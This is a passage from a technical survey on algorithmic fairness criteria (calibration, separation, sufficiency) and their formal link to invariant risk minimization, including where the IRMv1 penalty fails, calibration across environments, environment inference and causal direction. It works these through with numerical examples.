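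C + B = MSE × d, where d = P(G=1 | Y=1) − P(G=1 | Y=0).

MSE is the average squared error. C adds up the differences between the groups' outcome rates at each score, and B adds up the differences between their average scores within each outcome class. Both sums give more weight to scores or outcome classes that are common and contain a good mix of the two groups.

The proof starts from Cov(Y, G), which equals d · Var(Y) for a binary outcome. Splitting this covariance by score gives C + Cov(S, G), and splitting Cov(S, G) by outcome gives B + d · Var(S). Equating the two expressions for Cov(Y, G) gives C + B = d · (Var(Y) − Var(S)). For a calibrated score, Var(Y) − Var(S) is the mean squared error.

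In the running example d is 0.8, and the formula gives these values in the training population:

| Information used | Average squared error | Miscalibration C | Imbalance B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 |
| T only | 0.188 | 0.150 | 0 |
| G only | 0.090 | 0 | 0.072 |
| T and G | 0.080 | 0 | 0.064 |

Elzayn and Goldin call the total an unfairness budget and conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, because a more accurate score has a smaller total. But a small total can include a large violation. In the last row, positive people have an average score of 0.91 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 0. This gap of 0.71 adds only 0.032 to the total, because 90% of the positive people belong to one group. Violations in opposite directions can also cancel out.

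The conflict is mild when groups have similar base rates. A classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% has a positive predictive value of 80% in a group with a base rate of 0.5, and 77% in a group with a base rate of 0.45. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which tolerating small disparities left many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. Whether that helps depends on the gap in base rates and on how much disparity people will accept. For COMPAS, equal error rates would leave a gap of about 11 percentage points in positive predictive value.

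The conflict also depends on how the disparity between groups is measured. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves impossibility results for the ratio of the groups' risks rather than their difference. Error rates of 1% and 2% are far apart as a ratio, although they differ by only one percentage point.

Adding more criteria does not solve the problem. Smola and Smola consider criteria that each require some function of the features to have the same average in both groups. They prove that if the groups' features have different distributions, a model that satisfies any finite number of these criteria still violates another, even when base rates are equal. The violated criterion might be irrelevant to fairness, such as equal average height. Still, satisfying a finite list of criteria can't prove that no relevant difference remains.

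### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

The theorems above apply both requirements to the same output, either the score or the decision. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the decision. Both requirements can then hold when base rates differ, even with the same threshold for everyone.

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each of two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. In the first group, 80% of the people it flags and 20% of those it doesn't flag are positive. In the second group, the figures are 63% and 10%. If we replace each person's decision with the matching percentage as a score (0.80 or 0.20 in the first group, 0.63 or 0.10 in the second), the scores are calibrated in both groups. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the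 original decisions, so the error rates are still equal across the groups.

Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works exactly when, in each group, the share of positives among flagged people is at least the threshold and the share among everyone else is below it. If the second group's base rate were 10% instead of 30%, only 31% of its flagged members would be positive, so a calibrated score would put them below the threshold of 0.5.

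More informative features make the condition easier to meet. In the running example, it cannot be met at a threshold of 0.5. The odds of a positive label in group 0 are 1 to 9, so the odds among its flagged members are at least even only if the true positive rate is at least nine times the false positive rate. With the signal T, the ratio is at most three.

To find the most accurate score of this kind, Reich and Vijaykumar start from the best estimate of each person's risk and choose the pair of error rates with the lowest loss that meets the condition. They then randomly reassign some people's scores in a way that preserves calibration. Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated.

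They also simulated lending with data from an American household survey, requiring only equal true positive rates for people with more and less education. Without this requirement, the lender approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants in the more educated group and 66.1% in the less educated group. With it, the lender approved 72.7% in both, and its loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532. A model that left out sensitive features had a higher loss, 0.591, and approved fewer creditworthy applicants in both groups (60.3% and 51.8%).

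The method has drawbacks. Positive predictive values still differ, so a flag is stronger evidence in one group than in the other. The score depends on group membership, even though the threshold is the same for both groups. Because reassignment is random, two people with the same features and group can receive different decisions.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, start from the same kind of score but want the decisions to satisfy sufficiency. A single threshold generally doesn't achieve this, as the earlier example with predictive values of 90% and 75% showed. Benger and Ligett work out which pairs of predictive values each group's scores can produce and find the best pair that both groups can reach. The resulting rule uses group membership and may decide some cases partly at random. It generally can't satisfy separation as well, so they show how to find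 the sufficient rule that comes closest to satisfying it.

Another option is to keep the scores calibrated and equalize only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off, which the two equations in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues can illustrate. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3 and people in the negative class have an average score of 0.2 in both groups, calibration forces the average score of those in the positive class to be 0.8 in the first group and 0.53 in the second. Relaxing calibration may not help either, since Smola and Smola report that Stewart and colleagues (2024) found equal error rates incompatible even with a weaker form of it.

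### What follows for the choice of criterion

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Many researchers conclude that the choice depends on what the classifier is for. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who receives help staying out of trouble. A false positive then gives someone a service they did not need, whereas in sentencing it may lead to months in prison. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) points out more generally that statistical criteria do not specify whose errors matter or how much harm those errors do.

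In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) try to make the choice of criterion more systematic by asking what the data would look like in a fair world and how the recorded data came to differ from it. One might assume that in a fair world the outcome would be equally common in every group, or only that it would be equally common among people with the same features. The records might contain wrong outcomes or leave people out. The Dutch tax administration, for example, trained a fraud model on data that relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily. Favier and colleagues show that enforcing a criterion on biased data does not always recover the fair model, even when the criterion holds in the fair world. Their approach clarifies what people disagree about but can't settle it, because nobody can observe the fair world.

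Hedden's position removes the dilemma. If calibration within groups is the only one of these criteria that fairness might require, unequal error rates do not make a calibrated score unfair. Besides the arithmetic, his argument from the coins rests on two premises. The first is that an algorithm that predicts each coin from its true chance of heads is fair. The second is that fairness does not require any criterion that a fair algorithm can violate, which is hard to reject if "require" means "require in every case". Half the coins in each room land heads, so the argument does not rely on unequal base rates, and Hedden is doing more than choosing among criteria that the theorems show to be incompatible.

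The algorithm seems fair because people were assigned to the rooms at random and the labels give the exact probabilities. Neither is true of defendants, whose records may reflect unequal policing and whose risks nobody knows exactly. So the reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute may be right that some decision systems still need the other criteria. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but they can still be a sign that something else is unfair. The objections of Lippert-Rasmussen and Hu concern calibration itself, so even if they are correct, they do not show that fairness requires the other criteria.

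On a third view, the conflict results from unequal base rates, and policy should address those. Part of the inequality may come from incomplete records. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the true base rates may be closer together or further apart than the recorded ones.

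Where the difference in base rates is real, changing people's circumstances may reduce it, but a classifier in use today operates with today's base rates. Penn and Patty propose a faster way to remove the difference for outcomes that people choose, such as complying with a regulation. Their design first equalizes the error rates by randomizing some decisions, then adjusts the rewards or penalties in each group until both groups comply equally often. The predictive values are then equal too, because the base rates and error rates are equal.

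However, the same decision may then carry different consequences in different groups. In a simple version of the model, people comply if the expected penalty for not complying exceeds the cost of complying. If compliance costs everyone in one group twice as much, the penalty for that group must be twice as large. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, but here the heavier penalty falls on the people who find compliance harder. They also identify a broad set of circumstances where equal penalties are compatible with both statistical criteria. The approach can't help with outcomes such as disease, which people do not choose in response to a penalty.

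## Invariance across environments, and its formal match with group sufficiency

Group sufficiency compares groups within one population. Researchers who want a model to keep working in a new hospital or a new year compare environments instead, and the best-known condition they use has the same formula. A method for making models robust could therefore, in principle, also make their scores sufficient, but the most popular method enforces a much weaker condition than the one that motivates it.

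### Relations that hold in every environment

Researchers usually pool data from different sources and shuffle them before training. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this throws away information. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. In the pooled photographs, grass is a good sign of a cow. If we keep the two sets separate, we can see that the strength of this sign varies between countries. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is based on the idea that a relation that holds in every training environment is more likely to hold in a new one.

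A small numerical case shows how this can work. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus separate noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus separate noise with variance 1.

The environments differ only in σ². A regression of Y on X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in all of them. A regression on X₂ gives σ² / (σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when it is 20. That small difference is a sign that the relation with X₂ is unstable, but ordinary training doesn't use it. Given both features and σ² = 10, ordinary training puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂ and 0.09 on X₁. If something in a new environment sets X₂ to a million for every case, the resulting predictions become absurd, while the predictions of a rule that uses only X₁ are unaffected.

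To state the idea generally, let Φ(X) be the model's representation of a case, meaning whatever the model retains from the features. A classifier then turns the representation into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment and, among those, for the one with the lowest training loss. For squared error, and for log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome), the optimal prediction is the expected outcome given the representation. The requirement therefore becomes

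E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₁] = E[Y | Φ(X) = h, e₂]

for any two environments e₁ and e₂ and every value h that occurs in both. Creager and colleagues call this the environment invariance constraint.

### From environments to groups

If we replace the environment with the group and the representation with the score, the constraint becomes

E[Y | S = s, G = 1] = E[Y | S = s, G = 0],

which is group sufficiency. The match is exact when the outcome is binary, because the expected outcome is then the probability that Y = 1.

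A representation usually consists of many numbers, while a score is a single number. If a representation satisfies the constraint across groups, the best score computed from it is calibrated in every group. But that score can also be calibrated in every group when the representation violates the constraint, because people with different representations can share a score, and the differences between groups at those representations can cancel out.

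Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested treating groups as environments, but they did not say which fairness criterion would result. Creager and colleagues identified it as sufficiency and drew up a wider correspondence between robustness methods and fairness criteria:

| Quantity that the method equalizes or minimizes | Robustness to new environments | Fairness between groups |
|---|---|---|
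| Average loss, equal in every environment or group | Risk extrapolation | Equal risk across groups |
| Largest average loss in any known environment, minimized | Group distributionally robust optimization | None listed |
| Largest average loss under any reweighting of the data within set limits, minimized | Distributionally robust optimization | Fairness without demographic labels |
| Expected outcome given the representation or score, equal | IRM | Group sufficiency |
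| Average prediction given the true outcome, equal | Class-conditional adversarial training | Separation |
| Gap between outcome and prediction at each score, equal | None listed | Multicalibration |

Multicalibration requires calibration in every group that an efficient algorithm can pick out, not just in a few named ones. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) links it to robustness under shifts that change more than the distribution of the features. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of connection. In the first, a method for handling a shift also happens to help with fairness or another safety goal. In the second, the definitions of the two problems reduce to each other, so methods for either problem can be applied to the other. The invariance constraint and group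 sufficiency are connected in the second way.

The two fields use the same formula for different purposes. Robustness research treats the training environments as a sample and aims for good performance in environments outside it, while fairness research is usually concerned with the groups in the data. In either field, the constraint applies only to values that occur in both environments or groups, so a model that can tell them apart can satisfy it trivially by giving each its own set of values. The score that uses only G does this in the running example.

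### How the IRM penalty works

IRM is hard to solve as stated because checking whether a classifier is optimal in an environment is itself an optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues replace IRM with a simpler problem in four steps.

1. They turn the constraint into a penalty. The training loss gains a term for each environment that grows as the classifier gets further from being optimal there.
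2. They choose how to measure that distance. Comparing the classifier with the best one for each environment works badly. If a representation shrinks X₂ almost to zero, the best classifier compensates with an enormous weight on X₂, so the distance jumps when X₂ finally disappears. They use the slope of the loss instead, since a classifier is optimal when no small change to it would lower the loss.
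3. They fix the classifier. Otherwise, training could shrink the representation and enlarge the classifier's weights by the same factor, which reduces the penalty without changing a single prediction. They set the classifier to the number 1, so the representation is now the model's output f.
4. They extend the penalty from squared error to other loss functions.

The result, known as IRMv1, is

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w · f) at w = 1)² ],

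where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying every output by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If it would, the model pays a penalty.

With log loss, the output is the log odds h of the prediction p, and the derivative works out as the average of (p − Y) · h. The penalty is therefore zero when

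E[(p − Y) · h | e] = 0 in every environment e.

### Whether the penalty minimizes the sufficiency gap

When the representation is a single score and the environments are groups, the IRMv1 penalty does not always minimize the sufficiency gap, contrary to what Creager and colleagues write. A score that is calibrated in every group has a penalty of zero, because p − Y averages zero at each value of the score. But a penalty of zero requires only that one weighted average over all the values be zero, so an error at one value can offset an error at another.

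The running example contains a striking case. The score that uses only T is 0.75 or 0.25, which corresponds to log odds of 1.10 or −1.10. In group 1, it is too low by 0.214 for the 70% of people with the higher value, and by 0.5 for the other 30%. The average of (p − Y) · h is

0.7 × (−0.214) × 1.10 + 0.3 × (−0.5) × (−1.10) = 0.

The same happens in group 0 with the signs reversed, so this score has a penalty of exactly zero in both groups but a sufficiency gap of 0.30. The signal is right for 75% of each group, which matches the score's confidence, so making the score more or less confident would not help in either group. The score is too low throughout group 1 and too high throughout group 0, and multiplying the log odds by a constant can't correct that. A constant score of 0.5 has log odds of zero, so its penalty is also zero, but its gap is even larger, at 0.40.

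One could extend the penalty to test whether adding a constant to the log odds would help. This would add the condition that p − Y average zero in each group, which both of these scores violate. Still, two averages can't determine a whole calibration curve when the score has many values. The penalty can also wrongly penalize a sufficient score, because a score can be sufficient without being calibrated.

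Creager and colleagues support their view with a proof about which division into environments is worst for a given model. They sort the model's scores into narrow bins and show that the same division maximizes both the penalty and the violation of the constraint. But the penalty in their proof squares each bin's term separately. A penalty of that form would track the sufficiency gap. IRMv1 instead adds the bins together before squaring, so errors in different bins can cancel.

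Training also minimizes the ordinary loss, which might rule out the bad scores that the penalty allows. Arjovsky and colleagues expected it to rule out a constant output of zero, for example, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could make both the loss and the penalty small.

### Where invariant risk minimization fails

Some can, and the clearest example is a variant of Colored MNIST, the dataset on which Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM. For the original, they labelled the digits 0 to 4 as negative and 5 to 9 as positive, flipped a random quarter of the labels, and then coloured the images so that in training most positive ones are red and most negative ones green. The two training environments contain 25,000 images each, and in both, colour predicts the label better than shape does. On this data, IRMv1 relied much less on colour than ordinary training did.

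In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replaced each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. With squared error and the original error rates (25% for shape, and 20% and 10% for colour in the two training environments), the penalty still led to the predictor that uses only shape. They then made shape wrong 10% of the time in every environment, and colour wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In the table, outcomes are coded as 1 and −1, and the first two columns give the prediction when shape points to a positive outcome.

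| Predictor | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees | Loss in the two training environments | Loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest training loss with zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row has zero penalty, yet it depends on colour even more than the predictor from ordinary training. It is slightly overconfident when the two clues agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these errors cancel in each environment. A prediction of 0.29 corresponds to a probability of about 65%, but 69% of the cases with this prediction are positive in one environment and 75% in the other, so the predictor violates the invariance constraint. The loss term does not rule this predictor out, because the predictor fits the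 training data better than shape alone does. Adding more training environments doesn't help either, as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Kamath and colleagues report a similar failure for log loss. When they trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training, though not worse.

Exact invariance is also fragile. Suppose shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time in each of three environments, and colour gives the wrong label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. IRM then finds the right predictor. But if these rates move by half a percentage point or less, as they easily could in a random sample, strictly enforcing the penalty leaves only a predictor that outputs zero for everyone. A weaker penalty avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose its strength.

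A predictor that satisfies the true constraint may still have different losses in different environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors, one of which has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. IRM wrongly picks the other, which does better in all the training environments but worse in some new ones. Requiring the outcome and representation to have the same joint distribution in every environment would prevent this, but no representation can meet that requirement if base rates differ.

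The number of training environments also matters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have a stable relation to the outcome and others have one that varies between environments. All the features are normally distributed given the outcome, and the base rate is the same in every environment. If the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the best stable predictor only when there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some combination of unstable features looks stable in every training environment. A predictor that uses this combination has a lower loss than the best stable one, so IRM selects it. Images can have thousands of unstable features, but few datasets come from that many environments.

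For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best stable predictor near the training data and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny when there are many unstable features. Yet if the relation between those features and the outcome reverses strongly enough in a new environment, the predictor gets almost every case wrong. So a model with a near-zero penalty on the training environments can still rely on unstable features elsewhere.

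### Calibration in every environment

The first of these problems, that the penalty checks only one average, can be solved directly by checking the whole calibration curve, as Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*. They argue that if patients with a score of 0.9 turn out to be ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something unstable. They prove that a classifier that is calibrated in every training environment satisfies the invariance constraint. Conversely, if a score satisfies the constraint, a single conversion of its values calibrates it in every environment without raising its squared error in any of them. Calibration by group and group sufficiency are related in the same way.

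Their main theorem gives conditions under which calibration removes spurious features altogether. It makes four assumptions:

- The base rate is the same in every environment.
- Given the outcome, the features are normally distributed. The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means and covariances of the spurious ones vary.
- The classifier applies an invertible function to a weighted sum of the features.
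- The number of training environments is more than twice the number of spurious features, and the environments differ enough from one another. Almost every possible set of environments meets this last condition.

If such a classifier is calibrated in all the training environments, it gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It is then also calibrated in every new environment of this kind.

The reason is easiest to see from the weighted sum z. In environment i, let mᵢ be the difference between the average z of positive and negative cases, and let vᵢ be the variance of z within each class. If π is the shared base rate and we measure z from the midpoint between the two averages, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of the outcome as

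log(π / (1 − π)) + (mᵢ / vᵢ) · z.

The ratio mᵢ / vᵢ must be the same in every environment for z to mean the same thing everywhere. Any weight on the spurious features makes the ratio depend on means and covariances that vary across environments. Each environment adds an equation that these weights must satisfy, and with enough environments only zero weights satisfy them all. With too few, nonzero solutions remain, including the misleading combination of features that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. Calibration therefore improves on the IRMv1 penalty but still requires many environments.

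Wald and colleagues turn the idea into a training penalty that is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every environment. In the two-bit example where IRMv1 fails, the shape-only predictor and a constant predictor have zero penalty, and the shape-only predictor has the lower training loss. Across 300 models they trained on Colored MNIST by three methods, accuracy in the test environment had a correlation of −0.92 with average calibration error on held-out data from the training environments, and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty. Wald and colleagues regard their theorem as motivation more than justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

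This penalty is better than IRMv1 for achieving group sufficiency because, with groups as environments, it directly targets calibration within each group. Wald and colleagues applied it to a classifier of toxic online comments, with demographic groups as the environments. However, the theorem does not apply to groups with different base rates. The first term of the log odds differs between such groups, so even a classifier that uses only stable features is miscalibrated in at least one of them.

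### Finding environments without labels

All these methods need to know which environment each training example came from. Often nobody recorded this, and in fairness applications the law may restrict the collection of group membership. Creager and colleagues propose inferring the environments in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ordinary training.
2. Keep the reference model fixed and divide the training examples into the two environments for which it most violates the invariance constraint. In practice, the algorithm gives each example a probability of belonging to the first environment and adjusts these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
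3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, using IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

Colored MNIST illustrates why inferred environments can be more useful than recorded ones. Among red images, 80% are positive in one training environment and 90% in the other. Among green images, 20% and 10% are positive. Creager and colleagues define the sufficiency gap as the average difference between the two environments, so its maximum is 1. For a reference model that uses only colour, the gap is 0.1.

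Another way to split the 50,000 pooled images is to put those whose colour agrees with their label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour agrees with the label for 85% of the images, so the environments contain about 42,500 and 7,500 images. In the first, every red image is positive and every green one is negative, and in the second this is reversed, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. Shape still predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both environments, so a model that uses only shape satisfies the constraint. On this dataset, IRM did slightly better with the inferred environments than with the original ones.

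The worst division isn't unique, and the choice can matter a great deal. Another option is to put all the positive images in one environment and all the negative images in the other. The gap for the colour model would again be 1, but no informative score could satisfy the constraint, because at every score value the outcome would always be positive in one environment and always negative in the other. Something close to this happened when Creager and colleagues applied their method to online comments. The reference model they selected gave every comment the same prediction, so the inferred environments were the two classes. For the third step, they used group distributionally robust optimization, which can still work with such environments.

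The method also assumes that the reference model relies on the feature that the final model should ignore. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing how many labels they flipped in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% flipped, ordinary training produced a model that relied on colour, and their method did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Their method failed with less than 10% flipped, when the ordinarily trained model relied on shape. The algorithm cannot identify which feature is spurious. If a reference model for breast cancer relies on the patient's sex, environment inference may lead the final model to ignore sex, even though its relationship to breast cancer is real and lasting.

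Several spurious features cause a further problem. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) considers images with a misleading colour and a misleading patch, which are independent of each other given the label. If colour is the stronger clue, the inferred environments separate the images whose colour agrees with the label from those whose colour doesn't. The patch is equally reliable in both environments, so it appears invariant and the final model uses it. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues divide the data into groups within which the reference model's output doesn't predict the label. They prove that this works, with suitable reweighting, if the reference model uses only spurious features and captures all the information those features carry about the label.

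*ZIN* (2022) criticizes the approach of Creager and colleagues for depending on a given model and lacking a theoretical guarantee. It instead uses additional information about each example to assign the example to an environment. It trains a shared classifier and a separate one for each environment, and looks for the assignment that gives the separate classifiers the greatest advantage over the shared one. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions on the additional information for finding the invariant features in a fairly general setting. The method therefore still needs knowledge that the features and outcomes alone don't contain.

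Chen and colleagues also require label balance, meaning that the outcome is equally common in every inferred environment. The worst division of Colored MNIST satisfies this requirement, but the division inferred for MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, did not, where the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one environment and 0.17 in the other. They prove that without label balance, a score that satisfies the invariance constraint can't also be independent of the spurious feature among cases with the same outcome. This is essentially the conflict between sufficiency and separation, with the same exception for perfect prediction.

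Their remedy is to give some examples more weight until the labels balance. In the running example, the score that uses only T would then satisfy the constraint across groups in the reweighted population, but not in the actual one, where the base rates differ.

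## When group sufficiency and invariance demand different classifiers

Environment invariance and group sufficiency match when the environments are the groups themselves. But an environment such as a hospital or a year contains members of both groups. When such environments differ in how strongly group membership predicts the outcome, a score that implies the same outcome probabilities in every environment generally implies different ones in different groups.

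### Why no informative score can meet both demands

Suppose a signal T depends on the outcome in the same way in both groups and in every population. Its likelihood ratio, P(T=t | Y=1) / P(T=t | Y=0), is then the same for everyone, but the odds of the outcome given T also depend on the group's prior odds, π_g / (1 − π_g). By the earlier proof from Bayes' rule, a score built on T alone is not group-sufficient when base rates differ, unless T determines the outcome.

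For someone whose group we ignore, the odds are

P(T=t | Y=1) / P(T=t | Y=0) × P(Y=1) / P(Y=0).

The groups' separate base rates no longer appear, so they can change in any way without changing P(Y | T), as long as the overall P(Y) stays the same. The score that fails sufficiency is therefore invariant across all these populations.

A more elaborate score can't satisfy both. Take any score whose distribution, given outcome and group, stays fixed across populations, and any value s that people with both outcomes can receive. Let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of positive people in groups 1 and 0 who receive s, and b₁ and b₀ the corresponding shares of negative people. If group 1 makes up a share p of all positives and q of all negatives, the odds at score s are

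[p · a₁ + (1 − p) · a₀] / [q · b₁ + (1 − q) · b₀] × P(Y=1) / P(Y=0).

These odds are the same for all p and q only if a₁ = a₀ and b₁ = b₀. This condition is separation, which rules out sufficiency when base rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. The argument lets p and q vary freely, so group sizes may change too. Across only a few populations, a score might correspond to the same odds by coincidence.

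Requiring P(Y) to stay fixed is a serious restriction. If the base rate in group 0 of the running example rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes, the overall rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the probability that Y = 1 given a positive signal rises from 75% to 82%. Applying the same conversion to everyone can correct this error, but only if someone notices it.

### The running example

The table compares two scores with the true frequency of the outcome, in training and after the groups swap base rates.

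| Group and signal | Score from T only | Score from T and G | True rate in training | True rate after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G=1, T=1 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| G=1, T=0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| G=0, T=1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| G=0, T=0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The score from T alone is wrong in every row in both populations. But its errors cancel when the groups are combined, so 75% of all people with a positive signal are positive before and after the reversal. The score that uses group is correct in every row in training, but after the reversal it is off by 71 percentage points for everyone.

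After the reversal, this score is no longer calibrated, but it technically remains sufficient because each of its values occurs in only one group. With a slightly more accurate signal, sufficiency fails too. If T is right for 90% of people, its likelihood ratio is 9 or 1/9. A negative signal in group 1 and a positive signal in group 0 then both give even odds, so people from both groups receive a score of 0.5, which is calibrated in both groups before the reversal. Afterward, about 1% of the people with this score in group 1 are positive, compared with 99% in group 0.

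### When the features explain the difference between groups

The conflict disappears if the features account for the whole difference in base rates, so that Y ⊥ G | X. Knowing a person's group then can't improve on the best score based on X, so that score is sufficient.

Suppose that 90% of loan applicants with a steady income repay and 60% of the others do, whatever their group. In group 1, 80% of applicants have a steady income, and in group 0, 40% do. The base rates of repayment are then 84% and 72%, and a classifier that scores applicants 0.9 if they have a steady income and 0.6 otherwise is calibrated in both groups. Now suppose the proportions with a steady income switch to 40% in group 1 and 80% in group 0. The base rates also switch, as they do in the running example, but the scores remain correct. Sufficiency and invariance require the same classifier here. Separation fails, since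 before the change 86% of the repayers in group 1 had the high score, compared with 50% in group 0.

In both examples the groups swap base rates, so you can't tell from a table of groups and outcomes which classifier will still work after the swap. That depends on which conditional distribution stays fixed. In the running example it is P(T | Y), the distribution of the signal given the outcome, and in the loan example it is P(Y | X), the probability of repayment given the applicant's finances.

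The independence must also come from features that explain the outcome. If X includes the group column, Y ⊥ G | X is trivially true, yet the reversal still ruins the score. Even an explanation that holds in today's data may not last, since a recession could lower repayment at every income level.

### Causal direction

Whether P(X | Y) or P(Y | X) is likely to stay fixed often depends on whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, discuss diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia changes the image, and they consider it plausible that it does so similarly for men and women. If pneumonia becomes more common among women, X-rays of sick women look the same as before, but an ambiguous X-ray of a woman is more likely to show pneumonia. This is the situation in the running example.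 In the loan case, an applicant's finances affect repayment. If more members of a group find steady jobs, the mix of applicants changes, but a steady income may predict repayment as well as before.

Some work on invariance recommends predicting an outcome only from its causes. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that this approach leaves no features to use when the outcome causes all of them. Features that aren't causes can still be useful for prediction. For example, a shadow on an X-ray can be reliable evidence of pneumonia even though it doesn't cause the disease.

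In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which criteria the best possible score satisfies under two kinds of difference between groups. If the distribution of X differs between groups but P(Y | X) is the same, the best score from X is sufficient but generally violates separation. If base rates differ but P(X | Y) is the same, the best score from X satisfies separation but not sufficiency. In that case, adding group membership as an input restores sufficiency but breaks separation.

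Many real problems fit neither case. Makar and D'Amour mention electrocardiograms, where heart conditions look very different in children and adults. Parikh and colleagues consider a disease that tends to be more severe in one group, so its signs differ between sick members of the two groups. Forcing a model to represent these patients identically hides a real difference in severity. In such mixed cases, the best score from X alone generally satisfies neither criterion.

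Even the loan example is open to dispute. Asiaee and Aryan list credit among the problems where P(X | Y, G) stays fixed, which groups it with the X-ray example. Both readings have some merit, because income helps a borrower repay, while a history of missed payments looks more like a symptom of lasting financial trouble that also leads to default. A lender that uses both features can't decide between the readings by calling the problem causal.

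Pfohl and colleagues compared models with and without race and ethnicity on Californian census data. Knowing the group improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly every group, but it added little to predictions of who earned more than $50,000. The income task therefore looks closer to the loan example. However, this comparison is uninformative when the other features nearly reveal the group, because a group column then adds nothing in either case. Medical images often reveal sex, so an X-ray model could pass this test and still fail when base rates change.

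Using a penalty that does not match the causal direction can make a model more sensitive to the attribute it is meant to ignore. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained models on Amazon product reviews to make predictions that did not depend on whether a review was positive or negative. They tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The first task was to predict whether the product was clothing, which affects what the reviewer writes. A training penalty for violating separation made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while a penalty for violating independence made them more sensitive. The second task was to predict how many readers found a review helpful, which the text affects. The independence penalty matches this causal structure, and it reduced the sensitivity.

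### How group and outcome came to be linked

The causal direction alone doesn't determine the criterion. In the helpfulness task the features cause the outcome, as they do in the loan example, but the matching criterion is independence instead of sufficiency. The difference lies in why group and outcome are correlated. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, start from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a person's prediction would be the same if their group were different. They ask which statistical criterion corresponds to it in three situations:

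| Source of the link | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects how the outcome is recorded | Police record more of the crimes committed by one race | Independence |
| Outcome and group affect who is in the data | Sicker and richer patients are more likely to have lab tests | Separation |
| Features and group affect who is in the data | Finances and group influence who applies to a particular bank | Sufficiency |

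All three assume that group and outcome do not affect each other, and that group tells us nothing about the outcome except through this link.

Their first theorem covers the two situations where the data are a skewed sample. In both, the best counterfactually invariant score in the sample is also the most accurate possible score in the full population, though in the lab-test situation this requires the sample to have the same overall base rate as the population. In the running example, suppose both groups really have a base rate of 50%, and the 90% and 10% come from how someone collected the data. A positive signal then means a 75% chance in each group of the full population. The score from T alone is correct and sufficient there, and the criteria conflict only in the sample.

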